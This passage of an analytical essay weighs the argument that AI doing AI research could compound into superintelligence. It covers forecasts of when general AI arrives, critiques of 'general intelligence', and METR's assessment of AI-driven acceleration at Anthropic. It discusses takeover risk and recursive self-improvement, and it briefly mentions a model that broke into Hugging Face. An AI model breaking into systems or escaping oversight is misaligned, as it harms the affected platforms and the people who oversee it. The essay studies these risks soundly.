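Yann LeCun addressed the argument in Seoul on 12 October. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, which is a point about how far away such AI is. He also said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper standards building AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Both points dispute the argument's last premise, that superintelligence would be dangerous. He added that AI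 advances gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't appear suddenly, which disputes how quickly improvement could compound. Rebutting his views on LLMs would not answer these other objections.

LeCun also told his audience in Seoul that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. AI research consists largely of work in those two fields, so an automated AI researcher might arrive before an AI that can do everything else.

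### A reply that accepts the premise

The first premise of Chalmers's argument is that AI will arrive within "centuries". A critic who expects general AI in 2100 or even 2200 therefore accepts it. Ng's "hundreds of years" is compatible with the premise, but his "thousands" is not. Of the fellows who answered Etzioni, only the quarter who chose "never" clearly rejected it. To resist the conclusion, a critic who accepts the premise has to find fault with a later step or argue that the conclusion doesn't call for action yet.

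The second option is more promising than its critics often admit. If general AI is far away, that can be a good reason to wait, and there are at least three ways to argue this.

Early safety work may be wasted, because nobody knows what the first general AI will look like and research on one design may not carry over to the next. A team that set out in 1985 to make general AI safe would probably have studied programs built from hand-written rules, and much of its work would have had little to do with neural networks. Ng's remark about productivity is best read as making this objection. However, the objection applies mainly to engineering. Training researchers, working out what "control" means and negotiating agreements between governments depend much less on the details of a machine.

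Later generations may also be able to do the same work better, because they will probably have more knowledge, better tools, and a clearer view of the systems in question. They may be richer too. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a dollar invested today becomes about seven dollars in 40 years, so a donor who waits could pay for seven times as much research. But more money can't always make research faster. If each stage of a programme depends on the results of the last, seven teams working for five years can't replace one team working for 35.

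Another argument is that money for early safety work may do more good elsewhere. Ng worried more about machines displacing workers, a problem he expected much sooner. This argument can hold even if early safety work is useful, as long as the best alternative is more valuable. It gets weaker as more money goes to the alternative, because the most useful projects there are usually funded first.

### When to start preparing

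The case for waiting depends on how long preparation takes. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) expects human-level machine intelligence later than most AI scientists did, and doesn't consider it likely within twenty years. It still argues for more research, because it expects that making such systems safe will take several decades of research and coordination.

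Their reasoning suggests a simple rule. Let W be the expected wait for general AI, P the time that preparation needs, and M a safety margin in case the work takes longer than planned. Preparation should start once

W ≤ P + M.

Suppose general AI is expected in 40 years and the safety margin is 5 years. If preparation takes 15 years, it can wait another 20. If preparation takes 50 years, it should have begun 15 years ago, or 10 years ago without the margin. Two people can therefore agree about when general AI will arrive and still disagree about whether to start preparing now. A critic who gives only the 40-year estimate has not shown that preparation can wait, because that also depends on how long preparation takes.

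Defenders of the self-improvement argument often don't mention that the time needed to make general AI safe is uncertain. The estimate of "several decades" came from two people who wanted more research, and nobody has made general AI safe before, so there is no record of how long it takes. If it took five years and general AI were 40 years away, there would be a very good reason to work on something else first.

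The rule also depends on knowing how long the wait will be. Suppose instead that general AI, if it hasn't yet arrived, has a 2.5 per cent chance of arriving each year. The expected wait is still 40 years, but there is an even chance that general AI will arrive within about 28. After 20 years without it, the expected wait would still be 40 years, because the chance in each future year hasn't changed. Someone with a 15-year programme who followed the rule would therefore keep putting the work off until general AI arrived.

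With an uncertain wait, it makes more sense to ask how likely general AI is to arrive before the preparation is finished:

| Preparation needed | Start now | Start in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 32% | 59% |
| 50 years | 72% | 83% |

Delaying the 15-year programme by 20 years raises the chance of being unprepared for general AI by 27 percentage points. Suppose the probability that general AI causes a disaster is 0.2 if people are unprepared and 0.1 if they are prepared. The delay then adds 2.7 percentage points to the probability of disaster. A critic can weigh that increase against the benefits of spending the money elsewhere for 20 years, and anyone who thinks preparation makes no difference can set the increase at zero.

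The 50-year programme gains less from an early start, only 11 percentage points, because general AI will probably arrive before it is finished either way. It therefore looks less urgent than the simple rule suggested. But the calculation treats unfinished work as worthless, and thirty years of work on the programme would probably have some value.

A different spread of dates would change these figures. If we could be nearly certain that general AI won't arrive for 35 years, we could safely start a 15-year programme 20 years from now. The case for delay therefore needs confidence that early dates are very unlikely, as well as a late average. The size of past changes in expert estimates is some guide to how much confidence is reasonable.

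### How the estimates have moved

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by about 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. A year later, after ChatGPT appeared, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

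In the same survey, researchers who were asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, did not give an even chance until 2116. An occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap of almost 70 years shows how much the answers depend on the question, and it suggests that many were rough impressions. Critics and defenders should both be careful about quoting either date.

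Other forecasts define general AI differently. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question about the first general AI requires a single system that can pass a long Turing test, assemble a complicated model car and score well on exams and programming problems. The median forecast moved from several decades away in 2020 to the early 2030s by late 2024. A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 asked whether Bostrom would affirm that general AI existed by a given date. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median probability of about 20 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2100. There is a substantial chance of a long wait on these estimates, but a 20 per cent chance by 2050 is too large to ignore if preparation takes decades.

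The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), publishes some of the shortest forecasts and revises them often. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved his estimates in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | General AI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | General AI | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
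| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not all comparable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to be more capable, roughly good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.

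The move to later dates in 2025 came partly from a change of method. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed smaller gains from AI before that point. Kokotajlo also said that events were going somewhat slower than the scenario. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported his new estimate of "around 2030" and gave 2034 as the model's date for superintelligence.

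The AI Futures Project hadn't changed its mind about what superintelligence would do, so the delay didn't count against the argument. In the Independent's article, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, also separated the timing of the technology from its effects. He said that no expert really disagrees that AI could be humanity's last technology if people fail to make it safe, and that the open question is how far away and how likely that is. He overstated the agreement, since LeCun disagrees, but he was right to treat the date as a separate matter.

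In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. The April revision used newer models and a new version of a test that measures how long a task AI can complete. The August revision moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland's median had been around 2030. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

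Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The latest date came from extending a trend in how much AI workers say AI increases their output, and Lifland and colleagues warn that such reports may be too optimistic. They also published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the amount of acceleration they now infer from METR's figures. AI may be moving unusually fast, or the model may have been poor. Either is a reason to allow a wide margin around the new dates, later as well as earlier.

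Others who have seen the same evidence are less certain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also notes that people use "timelines" to mean different things, including when AI reaches a given capability, when humans lose the ability to change course, and when humans go extinct.

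In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks that forecasts that general AI will come soon rest on the wrong data. They rely heavily on benchmarks, where a computer can mark each answer right or wrong, and everyday research is messier. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the tasks AI can reliably complete in real work are much shorter than those forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam's argument that general AI is far away is stronger than Ng's because it uses measurements and names the forecasts they contradict. But he uses little if any data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration prompted the November update, so both sides could be right about the companies they studied.

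If Naam is right, general AI may be years further off than the AI Futures Project expects. That would change what to do first, but not when to start a programme that needs 15 years and a margin of 5, because any expected wait shorter than 20 years means starting now. A 15-year programme can't be finished by 2027, which is why Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown to lengthen the wait. If general AI were a decade away, research and training would have time to produce results. Mowshowitz recommends plans that would work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later, and rejects plans that would work in only one of those cases.

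## Whether "general AI" includes the ability to do AI research

Premise 2 is that a general AI could do AI research. This follows from the usual definition of general AI as AI that can do any intellectual task humans can, since AI research is one of those tasks. A critic who accepts the definition is therefore committed to the premise, even if they think general AI is a long way off.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, but he describes this step fairly in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. He objects to the definition of intelligence that he thinks the step depends on.

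Defenders can also use the definition to answer people who think intelligence is a collection of special-purpose parts. Several people in the forum thread *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* find this view convincing and attribute it to Robin Hanson. One commenter replies that a system that can't create new parts for itself isn't yet equal to a human, and that one that can could probably build an improved version of itself. This reply saves premise 2 by raising the standard for what counts as a general AI.

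### What the definition costs

"Any intellectual task a human can do" could mean any task that a typical person can do, or any task that at least one person can do. Very few people can do AI research, so only the second reading guarantees premise 2. An AI that meets this higher standard would also be harder to build.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a less demanding definition in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. By AGI they mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median human can't do AI research, and "most" allows exceptions, so a system could meet this definition without satisfying premise 2. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, as current models already are, and AI research might be one of them. But people would have to find that out by studying the system, because it doesn't follow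 from calling the system an AGI.

Their definition of ASI (artificial superintelligence) does include research ability. An ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. As a guide, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. A system that could outperform such a group at nearly everything could almost certainly do AI research. However, a defender of the argument can't use this definition in premise 1, because the argument would then assume superintelligence at the start, when it is supposed to reach it only at premise 4.

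Premise 2 requires a system between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues place a system there, without naming it, that performs at the level of human experts, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. Of their categories, this is probably the closest to what defenders of the argument have in mind, and it is much harder to build than a system at the human median.

The choice of definition also affects which forecasts a defender of the argument can use. None of the tests in the Metaculus question about the first general AI requires research ability. The AI Impacts question about machines that outdo human workers at every task does require it, and the researchers' combined forecast was more than a decade later than the Metaculus forecast. Different people made the two forecasts, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap. But a defender who uses the Metaculus date and then argues that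 a general AI can do research "by definition" uses the term in two senses.

### Chollet on specialised intelligence

Some critics think that "general intelligence" doesn't describe anything. Chollet argued this in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes and answers much of it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

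Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method can outperform random chance across all possible problems. He added that every intelligent system we know of is highly specialised. His examples were the AI of 2017, which played Go or sorted images into categories, and octopuses and humans, whose intelligence is specialised for being an octopus or a human.

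MIRI replied that the theorem averages over all possible worlds, including worlds with no patterns to learn, and that we don't live in one of those. It illustrated the point with a coin of unknown bias. Laplace's rule of succession predicts that after M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip will be heads is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

A predictor that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule estimates the chances from the flips so far. After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives tails a probability of 1/6. After a few hundred flips, it does almost as well as the fixed guess on the 73 per cent coin, and it can adapt to any other bias. But if the coin repeats the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule learns only that a third of flips are heads, whereas a person soon sees the pattern and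 predicts every flip. Each of these predictors handles a wider range of situations than the one before, so generality can come in degrees even if nothing is perfectly general.

This is a good answer to the theorem, but premise 2 doesn't depend on that answer. Even if Chollet is right that human intelligence is specialised, humans do AI research, so a specialised intelligence can do it. To refute premise 2, he would need to show that AI research in particular requires something machines can't have.

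Chollet's other argument comes closer to doing this. He holds that intelligence depends on its situation, so a "brain in jar" can't become arbitrarily intelligent by itself. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. MIRI replies that people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which evolution never prepared them for. It also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed the best human Go players after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

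AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules of Go are fixed and a computer can simulate the game perfectly, while AI research involves experiments that cost money and sometimes give ambiguous results. But an AI system at a large company would have the published literature, the company's code and computers, and human colleagues to work with. Its dependence on them could limit how fast it makes progress, and Chollet expects slow returns from self-improvement, but that is an objection to premise 3.

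### Kelly, Riemer and Peter on the ladder of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, similarly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which a machine could surpass us and "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but nobody would rank squirrels above people. He also thinks minds face engineering trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist, just as no single machine today can beat an average person at every physical task.

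*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes comparisons meaningless. Its example is playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting. The blog's author is worse than every major league center fielder at all of them, and so is plainly a worse player. A reader objected in the comments that we know what skills a center fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it matters less for premise 2. AI research is a particular job, and people can judge its results without a theory of intelligence, for example by checking whether a new training method produces a better model for the same money.

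Kelly's trade-offs may even favour the argument for risk. If specialists outperform generalists, a company that wants AI research done would build a specialist in AI research. Kelly's own list of minds that people might one day build or encounter includes a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still. He doesn't say how likely that is, and he suspects that every dimension of intelligence has a limit. But his case against a single scale of intelligence doesn't rule out the process Good described.

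Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter updated the objection in July 2026, after OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they write that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". The same AI model can outperform nearly all of us at drafting a contract, writing code or explaining a diagnosis, yet fail at something any child can do.

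Those failures don't settle whether a system could do research. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper that also rejects the single scale, argues that even a very capable AI would sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, so such errors alone don't show that it lacks general intelligence. It adds that excelling at one kind of task doesn't establish broad ability. A defender of the self-improvement argument therefore can't infer from a model's success in a mathematics competition that it could run a research programme.

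Riemer and Peter also argue that present AI can't make itself smarter. A model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed while it runs, so the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July learned nothing from the attack. Making a model smarter takes another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips. They accept that models help improve parts of their own systems, for instance by generating training data or writing code, but say this always happens within a process that humans start.

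All of this may be right, but it doesn't refute premise 2. Human AI researchers design new systems rather than rewire their own brains, and Good's machine was supposed to do the same. The argument requires an AI that can do the work leading to the next training run, even if that AI itself never changes. If humans always start the process, that is because of how companies operate today, which companies could change.

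The fixed parameters could also keep a system from learning on the job. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports Nick Bostrom's view that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but can't keep learning as it works. He compares it to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day". Research projects can last months, and much of a researcher's skill comes from remembering what went wrong last time. If written notes turn out to be a poor substitute for that kind of learning, a system could be excellent at short tasks and still be unable to do a researcher's job. This is a more serious doubt about premise 2 than the lack of a ladder, though engineers may overcome the limitation.

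### Marcus on undefined terms

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tells readers not to take Sam Altman and Elon Musk seriously when they announce a singularity, partly because, as far as he knows, no executive who makes such claims has defined the term. He says Altman made the same claim a year earlier in a blog post that didn't define the term either.

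The complaint about Altman's vagueness is justified. Riemer and Peter use Vernor Vinge's definition of the singularity, in which machine intelligence surpasses ours and improves itself so quickly that humans can no longer predict or control what happens. Altman could have said whether he meant that. But his vagueness is not evidence against Good or Chalmers, who did define their terms. According to The Week, Marcus also told his readers that if a singularity ever comes, it won't be in this decade. This is again the reply that it is far off, which is compatible with premise 2.

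Chollet, Kelly, and Riemer and Peter all give good reasons to avoid the phrase "general AI", or at least to use it carefully, but none of them shows that a machine couldn't do AI research.

### Replacing "general AI" with "automated AI researcher"

Defenders can avoid the dispute about generality by changing the first premise to say that people will build an automated AI researcher, rather than a general AI. Premise 2 is then true by definition, whether or not intelligence is general or can be measured on a single scale.

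The change also weakens the reply that general AI is far away. A general AI in the strong sense can do every intellectual task, including AI research, so an automated AI researcher can't arrive later than a general AI and might arrive much earlier. Someone who expects general AI in 2100 could be right even if machines can do AI research decades before then. They would need a separate reason to think that automated AI research is also far away.

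The new term also needs a careful definition. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives two. The strict one, cited from Daniel Eth, requires AI that can substitute for any remote research and development worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. The looser one, used in the paper's interviews, requires only that AI "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Today's coding assistants arguably meet the looser definition, but a tool that saves engineers some time may not be enough to make progress compound. The repaired argument works best with the strict definition, which is harder to satisfy.

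It also makes premises 4 and 5 harder to defend, because they depend on much broader abilities. An AI that is superb at designing training runs might be mediocre at persuasion, military strategy or biology. A startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about the uneven abilities of current models. The founder thought more uniform ability would make true recursive improvement more likely, because an uneven model could get stuck in areas where it lacks competence.

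Defenders can reply, as Chalmers did, that a machine designer doesn't need an ability itself if it can build machines that have it. The people who built AlphaGo Zero, for example, could not have beaten the Go champions whom their program surpassed. But a game of Go has an unambiguous winner, so the results showed whether the program was improving. Negotiating strategies and plans for running a country are much harder to score, and a machine skilled only at AI research might be unable to measure whether its successors were getting better at such things.

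A hypothetical example shows how the repair changes the argument. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that people will build an automated AI researcher, and that the first one is equally likely to be fully general or narrow. Suppose also that a general one would have an 80 per cent chance of leading to superintelligence, and a narrow one a 20 per cent chance.

| Starting point | Chance that people build it | Chance that superintelligence follows | Chance of both |
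|---|---|---|---|
| General AI researcher | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Any automated AI researcher | 60% | 50% | 30% |

If the argument starts from any automated researcher, it covers more of the ways superintelligence could arise, so the overall chance rises from 24 to 30 per cent. But the conditional claim weakens from 80 to 50 per cent, and a defender who changes the argument this way can't keep quoting 80 per cent. A critic can now also attack the step from a narrow researcher to broad ability, which would be a reply to the argument itself.

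### What AI researchers said in interviews

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about automated AI research in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops at two large machine learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. They asked those participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits.

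Most of the interviewees thought that AI could come to do AI research. Seventeen described a similar route, in which systems first become very good at programming, then work more independently, and eventually make scientific discoveries. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. (Another passage in the paper mentions a single dissenter, on the slightly different question of whether AI could improve without human help.) Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

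Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. The academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, and several of them weren't very worried about the risk even though they accepted the possibility. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Participants offered explanations that cast doubt on both groups. One PhD student said academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", so some may keep quiet. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, which also have an incentive to exaggerate to investors. But company researchers had watched several years of progress first-hand and had seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. The interviews can't show which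 of these matters most.

They also can't show what share of AI researchers holds any of these views. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14 per cent agreed to take part. Even if all 25 participants except the two clear dissenters accepted that recursive self-improvement is possible, that would be 23 of the 182 people invited, and nobody knows what the other 157 think. Searching for authors who had written about intelligence explosions probably produced a group unusually interested in the subject, although some had written as critics. A single author devised the categories for sorting the answers, and no second person checked them. Field and colleagues don't claim to have found a consensus.

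The reasons people gave in the interviews are more useful. One company researcher said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI discuss automated AI research at work. The repaired argument would make sense to people like these colleagues, even though an argument that begins with general AI might not.

In 15 of the interviews, participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was recognising which ideas are good, since a model can easily produce many. The distinction between having ideas and carrying them out affects what premise 2 requires, because a system that can only run experiments other people have chosen can't replace a researcher. A Stanford PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of the field. Yet the same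 student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years, which would already help to build the next system.

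## How much AI research AI systems do now

When Good and Chalmers wrote, no machine could do AI research, so they had to defend premise 2 by definition or analogy. AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, and people have started to measure how much this helps, though they don't all measure the same thing. If a company's researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, an AI could write most of the company's code and barely change what they achieve. And if good ideas are getting harder to find, researchers could achieve much more each day while the models improve only slightly faster.

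### What Anthropic reports about itself

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that each of its engineers contributed about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

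Tom's Hardware also reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and that on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks it succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released, reached about 52 times the original speed. Speeding up training code is real AI research work, but it is unusually easy to score, which makes it well suited to AI systems. Tom's Hardware added that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic had filed to go public days earlier.

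It is hard to estimate research output from lines of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried using standard economic models. He found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. Anthropic's own caveat casts doubt on that assumption. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did.

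In September Anthropic tried to measure research more directly. It said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This is closer to what premise 2 is about, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their ratings would affect the result.

### METR's study

The best evidence about the speed of progress comes from METR, a group outside Anthropic whose staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcounts and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key members of staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards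 Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings at length.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. A single benchmark is little use for measuring progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. An index can put models on a common scale even if their makers tested them on different benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. METR plotted each model's score against time and compared the slope of the line before and after October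 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would then have risen by 19 in a year. At that rate, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one year, measured by its earlier pace.

The result depends partly on which models METR included. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by adding newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in the rate. A single jump would matter much less than a lasting increase in speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed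 up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Their scores fit a lasting increase better, although three models are too few to be sure.

METR acknowledged other reasons its estimate might be wrong. It warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or language model can grade, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Progress on messier work could be slower, as Naam argues from OpenAI's data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison. But the estimate could be too low if AI is now taking over more research tasks.

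METR found an acceleration, and its best guess was that about 80 per cent of it currently comes from using AI in research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

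The simplest reading of that guess is that AI caused 80 per cent of the increase in pace. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would add 0.8, and progress would otherwise have run at 1.2 times the old rate. With METR's low figure of 1.3, AI would add only 0.24, and with its high figure of 3 it would add 1.6. The true contribution could also differ because the 80 per cent is a guess. None of these figures compares Anthropic with a company that uses no AI, since Anthropic's researchers already used some AI in 2024 and 2025.

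The finding surprised METR's team, which hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access to their models. On 20 November it published a further study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used only public models and also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

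### Twelvefold productivity

Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains than METR did. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, METR thought that people had put little effort into them, and that a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Suppose a project spends half its time on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and half waiting for training runs. It would take 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of the original time, which is less than twice as fast. Sincere reports of a twelvefold gain are therefore compatible with METR's overall estimate, but don't add much support to it.

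People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, even though they thought the tools made them faster. Today's tools are much better, so the trial is weak evidence about whether AI slows people down now, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

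METR found hints of the same problem in a survey it published in May 2026. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 in March 2027. METR (2026) reports that its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

It also isn't clear what a multiple of productivity means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets an earlier claim of a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large, on this demanding interpretation, very unlikely. A programmer who says "four times" may mean only that some code took a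 quarter of the usual time.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, which they did. Even the people who saw all the evidence thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than METR would like.

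ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His reasons are plausible, but readers still can't check the 80 per cent guess because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

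METR's earlier dealings with Anthropic suggest that it is willing to disagree with the company. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* repeats another objection, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

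Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning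 threshold.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. The company partly addressed where it stood on 10 November, when it said in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The filing is therefore not proof that an existing model has doubled the pace of research.

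### When agents work alone

METR measured how fast people and AI make progress together, and learned in interviews that AI mostly acts as an assistant. If Premise 2 means that a machine could do a researcher's job, it is a stronger claim, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

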